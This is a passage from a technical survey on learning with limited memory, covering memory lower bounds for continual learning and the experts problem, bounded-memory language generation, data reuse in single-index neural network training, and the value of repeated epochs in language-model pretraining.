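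A majority vote of functions in a class usually isn't in the class. If the learner has to output a function from the class, most of this memory saving disappears. Chen and colleagues proved that for some classes such a learner needs about k·d·b/(c³·ε) bits, up to logarithmic factors, so c passes reduce its memory by a factor of at most about c³. To use only about d·b bits, it needs at least about (k/ε)^(1/3) passes, compared with 4·ln(k/ε) for the vote. With a million tasks and an error of 0.1%, these formulas give 1,000 and 83 passes. With 100 tasks and an error of 1%, they give 22 and 37, so the theorem doesn't prove that such a learner needs more passes than the vote at that size.

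Every sample in this second proof has label 1, so a learner that may output any function can answer 1 to everything and needs no memory. But every function in the class gives 0 to most points in a few special blocks, so a learner restricted to the class has to find those blocks. To do so, it must follow a chain of clues that alternates between the first half of the tasks and the second. Each pass takes it only about two clues further, and the chain is slightly too long to finish in c passes.

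Both lower bounds are about the worst possible class, and tasks that resemble each other may need less memory. *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (2026) bounds the average error over all tasks for a learner that keeps about the same number of samples from each. The bound improves as the number of tasks grows. Chen and colleagues thought their multi-pass method might lead to practical methods based on replay, which mixes old data into new training, but they ran no experiments.

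### Following the best of many experts

A forecaster also faces a changing stream, but has to act every day instead of giving one answer at the end. In the experts problem, n experts offer advice each morning and the forecaster follows one of them. In the evening it sees every expert's loss for the day, a number between 0 and 1. Its regret after T days is its own total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. The losses don't have to come from a fixed distribution, and an expert who did well last month may do badly today.

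The classic method, multiplicative weights, gives every expert the same weight at the start and lowers each weight a little every day in proportion to that expert's loss. Each morning it picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to the weights. With n experts over T days, its regret is at most of order √(T·log n) for any sequence of losses. For 10,000 experts and a million days, that is about 3,000, or 0.003 per day, ignoring constants. But the learner has to store a weight for each of the 10,000 experts.

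*Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues, 2022) studies how well a learner can do without enough memory to store all the weights. It proves that achieving an average regret of δ per day takes at least order n/(δ²·T) bits of memory. Equivalently, a learner with S bits of memory has a total regret of at least about √(nT/S). In the example, this lower bound works out to an average regret of about 0.01 per day for S = 100 and about 0.03 for S = 10.

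This is close to finding one biased coordinate among many. If one expert is better than the rest by δ per day on average, testing all n experts in batches of S takes about n/(S·δ²) days. If that is longer than T, the learner will probably not find the good expert in time. The lower bound holds even when each day's losses are drawn independently from the same distribution, so it doesn't depend on an adversary choosing the losses.

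Srinivas and colleagues also found a method that matches the bound when the days come in random order. For arbitrary sequences, they could handle only cases in which the best expert makes very few mistakes. In those cases, a learner can follow the majority of a small pool of experts, drop each expert at its first mistake, and draw a new pool when the old one is empty. If the best expert is wrong on a tenth of all days, the learner soon drops that expert too.

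### Doing well without finding the best expert

*Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (Peng and Zhang, 2022) showed that a learner choosing among n experts can have low regret with less than order n memory, without ever knowing which expert is best. This had seemed impossible because naming even a roughly best expert at the end of an arbitrary sequence takes order n memory, and earlier methods all tracked every expert's total loss and favored those with the lowest.

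The learner divides time into periods and keeps a small pool of experts. At the start of each period it adds a few experts at random, and during the period it runs multiplicative weights on the pool. Deciding which experts to remove is difficult. If the learner removed those with the highest average loss, it could drop a steady expert because newcomers happened to do better for a short time, and it might not draw that expert again for a long time.

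Peng and Zhang's rule compares a newcomer only with older members of the pool, and only over the time since the newcomer joined. The learner removes the newcomer if any older member did about as well or better over that time. This keeps the pool small because a newcomer must do clearly better than every older member to stay, and since no loss is below 0, this can happen only a limited number of times.

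To see why the regret is low, suppose the learner added the best expert to its pool in a certain period. If it would later remove this expert, then some older member of the pool did about as well in the meantime. That member is in the pool whether or not the learner added the best expert, so the learner does fine over that stretch. If it would never remove the best expert, each such period gives it a chance of about 1/n to add that expert and keep it for good, so only about n of these periods can pass before it does. With memory of order √n, the total regret grows as T^(4/5), times a factor that depends on n.

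*Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* (Aamand et al., 2023) lowered the exponent from 4/5 to 2/3 for the same memory. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) then achieved regret of √(nT/S), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. Arbitrary sequences are therefore essentially no harder than random ones, as long as they do not change in response to the learner.

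Peng and Rubinstein use a stricter test. An expert stays in the pool only if it does better than a strategy that follows, in each period, whichever other member does best in that period. Only about log T experts can pass this test, because the advantage they need keeps doubling. But adding one expert can now change which others stay, so the argument about unlucky periods no longer works. They fix this by using only a small random sample of the pool to determine which experts to remove, so a new expert usually has no effect on the others.

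The logarithmic factors are very large. The method starts to trim part of its pool only when that part has more than about log⁹(nT) members. With 10,000 experts and a million days, that threshold is more than a trillion, so in practice the learner would track every expert.

Limiting a learner's memory raises its regret about as much as limiting its feedback. *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (2026) presents a learner that sees the losses of only two experts a day and has a regret of about √(nT), with memory that grows as a power of log n and log T. No learner that sees so few losses can do better, even with unlimited memory. This explains why memory matters little in bandit problems, where the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. According to *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026), constant memory is enough for nearly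 the lowest possible regret in those problems.

### An adversary who reacts

All these methods assume that the losses are fixed in advance. In a game or a market, an opponent can see the learner's past choices and respond. Multiplicative weights still works against such an opponent, but it has to track all n experts. Peng and Rubinstein proved that a learner facing this kind of opponent needs memory of about √n to keep its average regret close to zero, and that this is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

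Their adversary hides √n good experts among the n and spoils each expert for a while as soon as the learner has followed it. A learner with full records can switch to another good expert every day, but one with little memory knows only a few and must search for more once it has used them up. The adversary works in periods of √n/10 days, so it can spoil at most a tenth of the good experts at once. A typical good expert therefore loses at most about T/20, while a learner that can't find good experts loses about T/2.

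To keep up, the learner has to find order √n good experts within one period, each hidden among √n candidates. Peng and Rubinstein showed that this takes order n bits. With S bits of memory, the learner can carry at most S bits from each day to the next, or S·√n/10 bits over the period, so S has to be about √n.

The learner that achieves this watches new experts for some time before it follows any of them. It also splits a random sample of experts into one group for each day of a period, and follows each group only on that day. By the time the adversary sees which expert the learner picked from a group, the learner will not follow that group again in that period.

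To achieve an average regret of δ, this learner needs a memory of about √n/δ. With 10,000 experts, a memory of 1,000 gives an average regret of about 0.1, compared with about 0.003 when the losses are fixed in advance (again ignoring constants and logarithms). The lower bound on memory for small δ is only about √(n/δ), so the exact trade-off is still unknown.

A stronger adversary also knows today's probabilities before it sets today's losses. Peng and Rubinstein sketch an argument that sublinear regret against this adversary requires order n memory. Peng and Zhang had already proved a slightly weaker bound by treating the learner as a player in a game. A player with too few memory states has too few strategies to play every game in a certain family well.

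### Generating an unknown language with bounded memory

Producing sentences of a language is easier than identifying the language, much as doing well in the experts problem is easier than finding the best expert. The standard model treats a language as an infinite set of strings. An adversary picks one language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. The learner sees no examples of wrong strings. In 1967, Gold asked when a learner can eventually settle on the right language. This is possible only for very restricted lists. In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan required only that the learner eventually produce new, correct strings, and proved that this is possible for every list, even an infinite one.

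In earlier work on language generation, the learner remembers every string it has seen. In *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) studied a learner with no memory, whose output depends only on the current string. This learner outputs an infinite set instead of a single string, and the set must eventually lie entirely within the target language. They proved that generation still works for every list of candidate languages, as long as the adversary presenting the strings repeats each one only finitely often.

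Suppose the strings are the whole numbers and the list contains four languages:

1. the even numbers
2. the multiples of 3
3. the multiples of 5
4. the odd numbers together with 12

When the learner sees a number x, it goes down the list, at most as far as language number x, and outputs the numbers shared by all the languages it has reached that contain x. It stops before any language that would leave only finitely many numbers. After 18, for example, it outputs the multiples of 6, which is correct if the language is the even numbers or the multiples of 3.

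After 12, it also outputs the multiples of 6, because including the fourth language would leave only the number 12. If the fourth language is the true one, this output is wrong, as are the outputs after 1 and 3, where the learner stops before reaching the fourth language. Its outputs after all other numbers are correct. For every language on any list, only finitely many numbers lead to a wrong output, so every output is correct once the adversary has shown those numbers for the last time.

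Both conditions in the theorem are necessary. If the adversary can repeat a string forever, it can show 12 every other day and force endless mistakes. Generation without memory is then possible only if, for every string, the languages that contain it have infinitely many strings in common. If the learner has to output one new string instead of a set, it fails even when it knows the language, because it can't tell which strings have already appeared. The adversary can show the learner's reply to x just before it shows x, so the reply is no longer new when the learner gives it.

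### How much of the language the learner covers

A correct set may still be a tiny part of the language. Kleinberg and colleagues measured the share of the true language that a learner can guarantee to cover again and again. For infinite lists of languages, a learner with bounded memory can't guarantee any positive share. For a list of m languages, the best share a learner without memory can guarantee is 1/N, where N is the number of ways to choose ⌊(m − 1)/2⌋ items from m − 1. This share is 1/2 for three languages, 1/6 for five and 1/126 for ten.

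With five languages, the worst case splits the true language into six equal parts, one for each pair of the other four languages. Each part belongs to both languages in its pair. A string from one part could come from either of those languages, so the learner has to stay within both, and they share only that part.

These shares are also generous, because the fraction of the language that a set covers can rise and fall as we go through the language in a fixed order, and the share is the highest value this fraction keeps reaching. If we used the lowest such value instead, no positive guarantee would be possible for three or more languages.

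Remembering the most recent strings doesn't improve the guarantee, however many the learner keeps. The adversary can put long runs of uninformative strings between the useful ones, so that the learner never holds two useful strings from different parts at once. The guarantee improves if the learner stores a string only when it rules out a language that was still possible, because each stored string then shortens the list of possible languages by at least one. With ten languages, four strings chosen this way raise the guaranteed share from 1/126 to 1/10, and eight raise it to the whole language.

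Memory limits more easily prevent a learner from identifying the language exactly. With unlimited memory, a learner can identify the right language in any finite list. If it remembers only its last guess, it fails on at least one list of three languages. But Kleinberg and colleagues showed that, for any finite list, such a learner can settle on a language that differs from the true one in only finitely many strings. The learner orders the languages so that smaller ones come first, ignoring finite differences, and moves to the next language whenever a string contradicts its guess. The researchers left open which infinite lists allow a learner to get this close to the true language.

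Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, independently measured memory in bits. They considered languages that can be recognized by a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, s. With memory polynomial in s and the size of the alphabet, their learner eventually outputs only strings in the language and misses none longer than 2s − 2 symbols. With 20 states and a two-symbol alphabet, it may miss strings of up to 38 symbols, and the alphabet allows more than 500 billion strings of those lengths.

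It moves through the possible languages in order, like the learner that remembers only its last guess. There are exponentially many, so it can't store the order and instead recomputes the order whenever it needs the next language.

Covering the short strings as well takes far more memory. Suppose the alphabet has size a and the learner may miss at most a^((1−η)s) strings, for some η between 0 and 1. Flammarion and colleagues proved that the learner needs a number of bits exponential in η·s. In the proof, one person feeds the learner a long list encoded as strings, and a second person later asks for a single entry. The learner can answer only if its memory holds the whole list, because any entry could be requested. With exponential memory, the learner can store all the short strings it has seen and identify the language exactly.

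These theorems guarantee that the learner makes only finitely many mistakes, but they don't limit how many strings the learner may see before the last mistake, because the adversary can delay it arbitrarily long.

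## Small neural networks trained with and without reused data

Gradient training can fail to learn long parities even when it has enough memory. Similarly, because of how it updates its parameters, one-pass SGD may need a huge number of samples for some tasks that another learner with the same memory could learn from few.

Researchers have studied this in most detail for single-index models, in which the label depends only on the input's component along one hidden direction. Each input x consists of d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The label is a fixed function of z = θ·x, such as y = z², where θ is a vector of length 1 in the hidden direction. The learner trains a neuron that applies its own function to w·x, aiming to make the weights w point along θ.

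The alignment of w and θ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A random w has an alignment of magnitude about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Any method needs order d samples to raise the alignment to a fixed level such as 0.5, because θ consists of d numbers. With unlimited computing time, order d samples are also enough.

### The information exponent

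Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how many samples one-pass SGD needs. The number depends on the information exponent k, which is the degree of the first polynomial in the series z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, … that correlates with the label. These are Hermite polynomials, and any two of them are uncorrelated when z has a standard normal distribution.

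| Curve | k | Reason | Samples for one-pass SGD | For d = 1,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = z³ | 1 | The average of y·z is 3 | order d | 1,000 |
| y = z² | 2 | The average of y·z is 0, and that of y·(z² − 1) is 2 | order d·log d | 6,900 |
| y = z³ − 3z | 3 | The first two averages are 0, and that of y·(z³ − 3z) is 6 | order d² | 1,000,000 |

For any k of 3 or more, the number of samples needed is of order d^(k−1). The first and last curves in the table look similar, but subtracting 3z removes exactly the part of z³ that correlates with z. At d = 1,000, removing that part multiplies the number of samples needed by about a thousand.

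The exponent k matters because SGD starts with an alignment m of only about 1/√d. While m is small, alignment with θ lowers the average error by an amount proportional to m^k, so the gradient that turns the neuron towards θ is proportional to m^(k−1). For k = 1, this gradient has its full strength from the start. For k = 2, it grows in proportion to m, so m grows exponentially and takes order d·log d samples to reach a fixed level.

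For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the initial pull is only about a thousandth of its full strength. That alone would raise the number of samples needed to about d^1.5. But each sample also pushes the neuron in a random direction, and over that many samples the random pushes would outweigh the pull unless the learner took steps about √d times smaller. Smaller steps raise the total to d² samples.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these numbers are right up to factors of log d, but for k of 3 or more their lower bound assumes steps this small. If the steps can be as large as those for k = 1, the proof rules out success only with fewer than about d^(k/2) samples, which is about 32,000 for k = 3 and d = 1,000.

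If k is at least 2, this initial search uses nearly all the data. Once the alignment reaches a fixed level, on the order of d more samples bring it close to 1, whatever k is. Ben Arous and colleagues ran simulations with d = 3,000. From random starts, they gave SGD 300,000 samples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and the search took most of the training. When they instead started the neuron at an alignment of 0.5, 1.5 million samples were plenty for either curve.

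### Two steps on the same data

Under squared error, the part of the gradient that depends on the label is proportional to y·σ′(w·x)·x, where σ′ is the derivative of the neuron's activation function. In one-pass SGD, the weights w come from other samples, so the current sample's label affects this term only through the factor y. As with parities, the average update therefore depends only on how the label itself correlates with functions of the input, and for z³ − 3z those correlations are very weak near the start of training.

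Using a sample a second time changes this. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate the effect with a neuron whose weights start at zero:

1. The first step adds a small multiple of y·x to the weights.
2. The learner computes w·x again for the same sample. The result is now proportional to y·|x|². Since |x|² is close to d and the step size is of order 1/d, this equals c·y for some constant c of ordinary size.
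3. The second gradient is therefore proportional to y·σ′(c·y)·x. The label has passed through the curve σ′, so the update can contain y², y³ and higher powers of the label.

For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is 0, but the average of y³·z is 324. The cubed label therefore has an information exponent of 1, and the learner gets a full-strength pull from the start. Lee and colleagues proved that for any polynomial curve, some power of the label has an exponent of at most 2. If the curve isn't even, meaning it doesn't always give z and −z the same label, some power has an exponent of 1.

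The same thing happens when the learner computes each step from a whole batch. After one step on a batch of order d samples, the neuron may still be no more aligned with θ than a random neuron. But its weights now contain a small copy of each input in the batch, multiplied by that input's label. When the neuron processes one of these inputs again, that input's copy changes w·x by an amount that depends on the label. The other copies together add random noise of about the same size, which largely averages out over the batch. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) call this "hidden progress" in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*.

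After one gradient step, the neuron's weights contain information that becomes useful only when the same inputs are used again. This makes them similar to the memory of the imaginary learner that complicated the two-pass proofs for parities.

Three groups proved theorems about this effect in 2024, each using a different way of reusing data. Dandi and colleagues took two steps on one batch of order d samples and proved that this suffices to reach a fixed alignment for a broad class of curves, including all polynomials that aren't even. In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues used each sample for two gradient calculations in a row and then discarded it. Their method needs order d samples for polynomials that aren't even and order d·log² d for even ones.

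Lee and colleagues used each batch for two steps before drawing a fresh one, and then also trained the network's output layer. For any polynomial curve, their network reaches a low error on new inputs with a sample count of d times a power of log d. However, they designed the neurons' curves for the proof, and the constant grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree.

The table compares these results for d = 1,000, again without constants. The curve for k = 4 is the next Hermite polynomial, z⁴ − 6z² + 3, which is even. The second row shows an earlier improvement that Lee and colleagues describe, in which one-pass SGD runs on a smoothed loss.

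| Method | Samples for k = 3 | Samples for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| One-pass SGD with a smoothed loss | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Each sample used twice | 1,000 | 48,000 |

Other researchers had conjectured that SGD with squared error could not do better than d^(k/2), the number in the second row, even if it reused data. The theorems refute this conjecture.

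All three groups also ran simulations. Dandi and colleagues trained one neuron with d = 5,000 and 15,000 samples per batch, and averaged the results over 32 runs. For z³ − 3z, two steps on the same batch produced a clear alignment, while a neuron given a new batch at every step learned nothing. For the even curve with k = 4, the neuron learned nothing with either method in the few steps they simulated. This agrees with their theorem that no fixed number of steps is enough for an even curve.

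Arnaboldi and colleagues trained for longer, with d = 8,192 and 40 runs per curve. Their method learned the k = 3 curve in a number of steps proportional to d and the k = 4 curve in order d·log d steps, whereas ordinary one-pass SGD needs order d² and d³ steps, respectively. Lee and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 neurons on z³ − 3z. Taking 16,384 steps on a single batch of roughly d samples was enough for a low error on new inputs. One-pass SGD had not found the hidden direction even with order d² samples.

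### Several hidden directions

In a multi-index model, the label depends on a few hidden components z₁, z₂ and so on. One-pass SGD can sometimes learn them one after another. For y = z₁ + z₁·z₂, it learns z₁ from order d samples. Once the network responds to z₁, the second term lets it learn z₂ almost as quickly. Researchers call such functions staircases.

In other functions, such as y = z₁ + (z₂³ − 3z₂), knowing z₁ doesn't help to find z₂, so one-pass SGD learns the first direction quickly but needs order d² samples for the second. Arnaboldi and colleagues' method finds both with order d samples.

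Using samples twice doesn't help with every function. For example, it doesn't help when the label is the sign of z₁·z₂·z₃, a parity function of three signs. Because this label is always +1 or −1, any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label, so the second gradient can't expose a stronger signal. Arnaboldi and colleagues proved that the product of m signs has an information exponent of m before and after any transformation of the label.

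Adding a term proportional to z₁² − 1 to the label can remove this obstacle, because the network can find the first direction from that term and then use that direction to find the other two. In simulations with d = 1,024, the method found all three directions in on the order of d·log d steps. Without the extra term, it didn't find them in that time.

### The same gain in a single pass

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, object that these results don't show a benefit from rereading data itself, because one-pass SGD with a modified loss achieves the same gain. Arnaboldi and colleagues had similarly pointed out that if the learner knows which transformation of the label works, it can transform each label as it arrives and run ordinary one-pass SGD.

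The curve z³ − 3z allows an even simpler method. The label is above 2 only when z is above 2, and below −2 only when z is below −2. A one-pass learner can keep a running total, adding each input whose label is above 2, subtracting each input whose label is below −2, and ignoring the rest. This uses only about one sample in 22, but the components of these inputs along θ add up, while their other components tend to cancel. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 samples, the total has an alignment of about 0.85 with θ. The learner stores 1,000 numbers, as many as the neuron has weights.

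One-pass SGD therefore needs a million samples for this curve because of its training rule, not because it makes a single pass or has a small memory. The method of Arnaboldi and colleagues is also a one-pass learner in the sense used for memory bounds, because it does all its work on a sample before the next one arrives. These lower bounds for SGD do not apply to memory-bounded algorithms in general.

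Using samples twice still has a practical advantage because the learner doesn't have to know the curve or choose a transformation. The gradient steps produce many powers of the label at once, and whichever one carries a strong signal moves the neuron.

### Reading the whole dataset at every step

Curves that are even, such as z², are a better test of whether rereading helps. Because z and −z give the same label, the information exponent stays at 2 under any transformation of the label. Changing the loss to transform the label therefore doesn't remove the log d factor from the number of samples one-pass SGD needs. Kovačević and colleagues asked whether full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all n samples, can remove it.

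In the first setting, the loss rewards outputs that correlate with the labels, and the length of the neuron's weight vector is fixed at 1. Reusing data does not help for the quadratic curve z². If the number of samples is far below d·log d, the final alignment is close to zero however long training continues.

The reason is that training under this loss amounts to repeatedly multiplying the weights by the same matrix, the average of 2y·xxᵀ over the samples. The weights end up in whichever direction this matrix stretches most. With unlimited data, it would stretch θ by a factor of 6 and all perpendicular directions by a factor of 2. With limited data, a single sample with an extreme label can stretch its own direction more than θ is stretched. For d = 1,000 and 2,000 samples, the largest label is typically about 12, and that sample alone stretches its own direction by a factor of about 12.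 The largest label grows with log n, so the number of samples per dimension has to grow too.

Kovačević and colleagues then capped the curve in both the labels and the neuron, so that it follows z² up to a limit M and soon levels off. This keeps any single sample from dominating, and they proved that full-batch descent achieves a high alignment with order d samples if M is large enough. One-pass SGD still needs order d·log d samples, because the capped curve's information exponent is still 2. The two methods therefore need different numbers of samples to train the same neuron with the same loss, and a transformation of the labels can't explain the difference.

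They also proved a stronger result for squared error. If the weights start very close to zero, full-batch descent gets within any desired distance of θ (or −θ, which fits the data equally well). Finding the direction takes order d samples and order log d steps, and the error then shrinks by a constant factor per step.

The gain is only a factor of log d, which is about 7 for d = 1,000 and 14 for d = 1,000,000. The theorem also requires at least C·M⁴·d samples, for some constant C. The simulations used M = 8, so even if C were 1, the theorem would require 4,096 samples per dimension. The paper describes a refinement that lowers M⁴ to about M², or 65 samples per dimension, which is still far more than log d for any realistic d. In the simulations, however, the samples needed per dimension hardly changed as d grew when the capped curve was used, but grew with log d for the plain quadratic. Under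 squared error, ten samples per dimension were enough to find the hidden direction.

Even this separation applies to SGD, not to every one-pass learner. The lower bound for SGD covers step sizes only up to order 1/d, and Kovačević and colleagues say that a bound for every batch size and schedule of step sizes would be difficult to prove. A learner with room for a d × d table can add up the matrix in a single pass as the samples arrive, then compute the direction that the matrix stretches most. For the capped curve, this takes order d samples. For d = 1,000, the table has a million entries, while the neuron has a thousand weights. The theorems leave open whether some other one-pass learner could find θ from order d samples while storing only about d numbers.

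### Exact thresholds for full-batch training

A method that needs order d samples could need d or 100d. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculated the constant for full-batch training of a single neuron on labels y = z². For d = 1,000, the best known algorithm starts to work at about 500 samples, and no method can work with fewer. A neuron with the common GeLU activation needs about 6,000 samples from a random start. One with a bounded activation that is roughly quadratic near zero needs about 3,600.

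These labels follow the plain quadratic curve, for which rereading didn't help with the correlation loss. Montanari and Wang used the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors and so limits the effect of extreme labels. Kovačević and colleagues limited that effect by capping the curve. The benefit of rereading data therefore depends on the loss as well as the data.

Montanari and Wang divide training into two stages. In the first few steps, the neuron fits accidental features of the training set and gains no lasting alignment with θ. Its later progress depends on the curvature of the training error around the weights it has reached. With enough samples, the error curves downwards in a direction with a noticeable component along θ, and the neuron can escape along that direction, which takes on the order of log d steps. With too few samples, no direction of downward curvature points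 towards θ.

The early steps make the hidden direction harder to find. For the GeLU neuron, recovering θ from the curvature at the random start would take about 4.35 samples per dimension. After ten steps this rises to 5.85, and it levels off at around 6. When Montanari and Wang instead started the neuron from the output of the best known algorithm, it needed about a fifth as many samples as from a random start.

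The curvature results are proved for any fixed number of steps, but the claim that curvature decides the outcome of longer training rests on a heuristic argument and simulations. In the simulations, neurons with d between 1,000 and 4,000 were trained for up to 1,000 steps, with 60 runs per setting. The success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 around the predicted thresholds.

The two stages also produce grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and only much later starts to do well on new data. With d = 5,000 and 25,000 samples, which is below the threshold, the GeLU neuron's training error fell but it never found the hidden direction. With 50,000 samples, it found the direction after about 300 steps, long after it had begun to overfit. With 75,000 samples, this took about 100 steps, and with 250,000 the neuron learned so quickly that there was hardly any delay between fitting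 the training data and finding the direction.

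## Training and updating large language models on a stream

Developers train large language models with the same kind of gradient steps as the small networks above, but with billions of weights and trillions of tokens (short pieces of text). A training run that reads each token once is a one-pass learner, so the memory bounds apply to it in principle, but they restrict it very little in practice. Most of what researchers know about how these models learn and forget comes from experiments.

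### What a training run carries forward

The memory of a training run consists of the numbers it keeps from one batch to the next, which are the model's weights and the optimizer state. For AdamW, a common optimizer, the state is two running averages per weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. The gradients and intermediate results for the current batch are working space and don't count toward this memory. A copy of the training text on disk doesn't count either, as long as the run never rereads it.

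A model with 10^11 weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^12 bits, or 200 gigabytes. The two running averages that the AdamW optimizer keeps for each weight, stored at the same precision, bring the total to 4.8 × 10^12 bits. The Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025). At 17 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, that is about 6 × 10^14 bits, nearly 400 times what the 10^11 weights hold.

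Until about 2023, most large models were trained on their text only once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) names one exception, the Galactica models, which were trained on theirs 4.25 times. Text has since become scarcer relative to computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Training sets also contain duplicate documents, and developers deliberately repeat high-quality text, as Min (2026) notes in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*. Outsiders can rarely count these repetitions because most developers don't release their training data.

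### The parity bound at realistic sizes

Raz's threshold for learning parity functions in one pass is n²/25 bits of memory, where n is the sample length in bits. For a model whose weights hold 1.6 × 10^12 bits, the theorem applies only if samples are longer than about 6.3 million bits, or 370,000 tokens. A training sample of 100,000 tokens has 1.7 million bits, which gives a threshold of about 1.2 × 10^11 bits, or 7% of what the weights hold.

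This comparison is only an illustration, because text doesn't consist of random bits and nobody trains a language model to find a parity over every bit of a long document. Samples of a million tokens would put the model below the threshold, but we couldn't infer from that how well it learns from ordinary text.

The update rule would limit parity learning at much shorter string lengths than memory would. For strings of 1.7 million bits, compact Gaussian elimination needs about 7 × 10^11 bits of memory, which would fit in the weights. Gradient training with large batches or rounded arithmetic would still fail, as it does on far shorter parities.

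Gradient training also leaves much of a model's nominal memory unused. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that put the capacity of modern language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at most a quarter of the nominal capacity of 16-bit weights. This is an experimental result about trained networks, and a different learner could use all 16 bits.

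### How many passes are useful

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models and compared runs that used the same compute on different amounts of unique text. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, was trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, was only 0.5% higher than when the same model was trained on one pass through 178 billion tokens. They fitted a formula in which r repetitions of a text are worth 15·(1 − e^(−r/15)) times as much fresh text. Three repetitions are worth 2.7 times the original amount, fifteen are worth 9.5 times, and no number is worth more than 15 times.

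Extra epochs can harm a model, because it starts to fit accidental details of its training text. The formula leaves out this effect and predicts that extra epochs will, at worst, do nothing. In Muennighoff and colleagues' own experiments, the loss of models trained for 44 epochs began to rise partway through training.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on various amounts of fresh text, so that for every run with repeated text they could look up how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. In runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs. With 300 tokens per parameter,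 this took about ten epochs. About a quarter of the runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. Nearly all of these had many epochs and very little text per parameter.

How much repetition hurts in these experiments depends almost entirely on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. For a model with 300 million parameters that reads six billion unique tokens four times, Chai and Xiong's formula gives a penalty of 0.003 bits per byte compared with all-fresh data. With 600 million unique tokens, the penalty is about 0.03. A rule such as "four epochs do almost no harm" therefore holds only if the model has enough unique text for its size.

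The best number of epochs also depends heavily on the training recipe.

| Experiment | Unique tokens | Parameters | Epochs at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, tuned weight decay | 200 million | 300 million | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned weight decay | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 8 |
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 127 million | about 15 |
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 2 billion | about 4 |
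| Min, before tuning the batch size | 1 billion | 153 million | 40 |
| Min, before tuning the batch size | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 8 |
| Min, small batches and adapted recipe | 1 billion | 153 million | 240 |
| Min, small batches and adapted recipe | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 32 |

Kim and colleagues found that the usual weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, is far too weak when a large model is trained repeatedly on a small dataset. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they raised the weight decay about thirtyfold, larger models again did better than smaller ones.

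Min obtained a similar benefit from smaller batches, whose noisier gradients seem to keep the model from fitting accidental details. The order of the text matters too. With small batches, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.011 when it read the text in the same order every time, as the theory's q-pass learner does. Shuffling the text before each epoch lowered the loss to 2.977, and cutting the documents into new sequences each time lowered it to 2.971. Chai and Xiong found a much larger effect. Repeating each portion of the text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repetitions over the whole run.

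Training with small batches takes a long time because the steps must run one after another. Min's extrapolation suggests that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion unique tokens, could need more than 20 years to get the full benefit of repetition.

Another way to use compute when data is scarce is to train several models separately and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimate that such ensembles, combined with larger models and stronger weight decay, could match the standard recipe with about a fifth of the data. They also trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. Brown, Bun and Smith's explanation of pruning and distillation is only an analogy here, because their theorem covers a single pass. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026)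 also reports steady gains from ensembles, on 100 million unique tokens.

The evidence on repetition is therefore experimental, and most of it comes from models with at most two billion parameters. The leading commercial models are far larger, so the exact numbers of epochs may not apply to them.

### When rereading replaces fresh data

Kovačević and colleagues point out that theorems about the value of a second epoch exist mainly for linear regression. These theorems apply to SGD, not to every learner with limited memory.

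Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, considered inputs whose variance in direction i is i^(−a), so they vary less in each successive direction. Direction i contributes i^(−b) to the label. Suppose a is 2, b is 1.5 and there are a million samples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, SGD learns the first 1,000 directions in one pass, and the directions it misses leave an error of about 0.03. After a hundred passes it has learned 10,000 directions and the error is about 0.01. One pass over 100 million fresh samples would give the same result.

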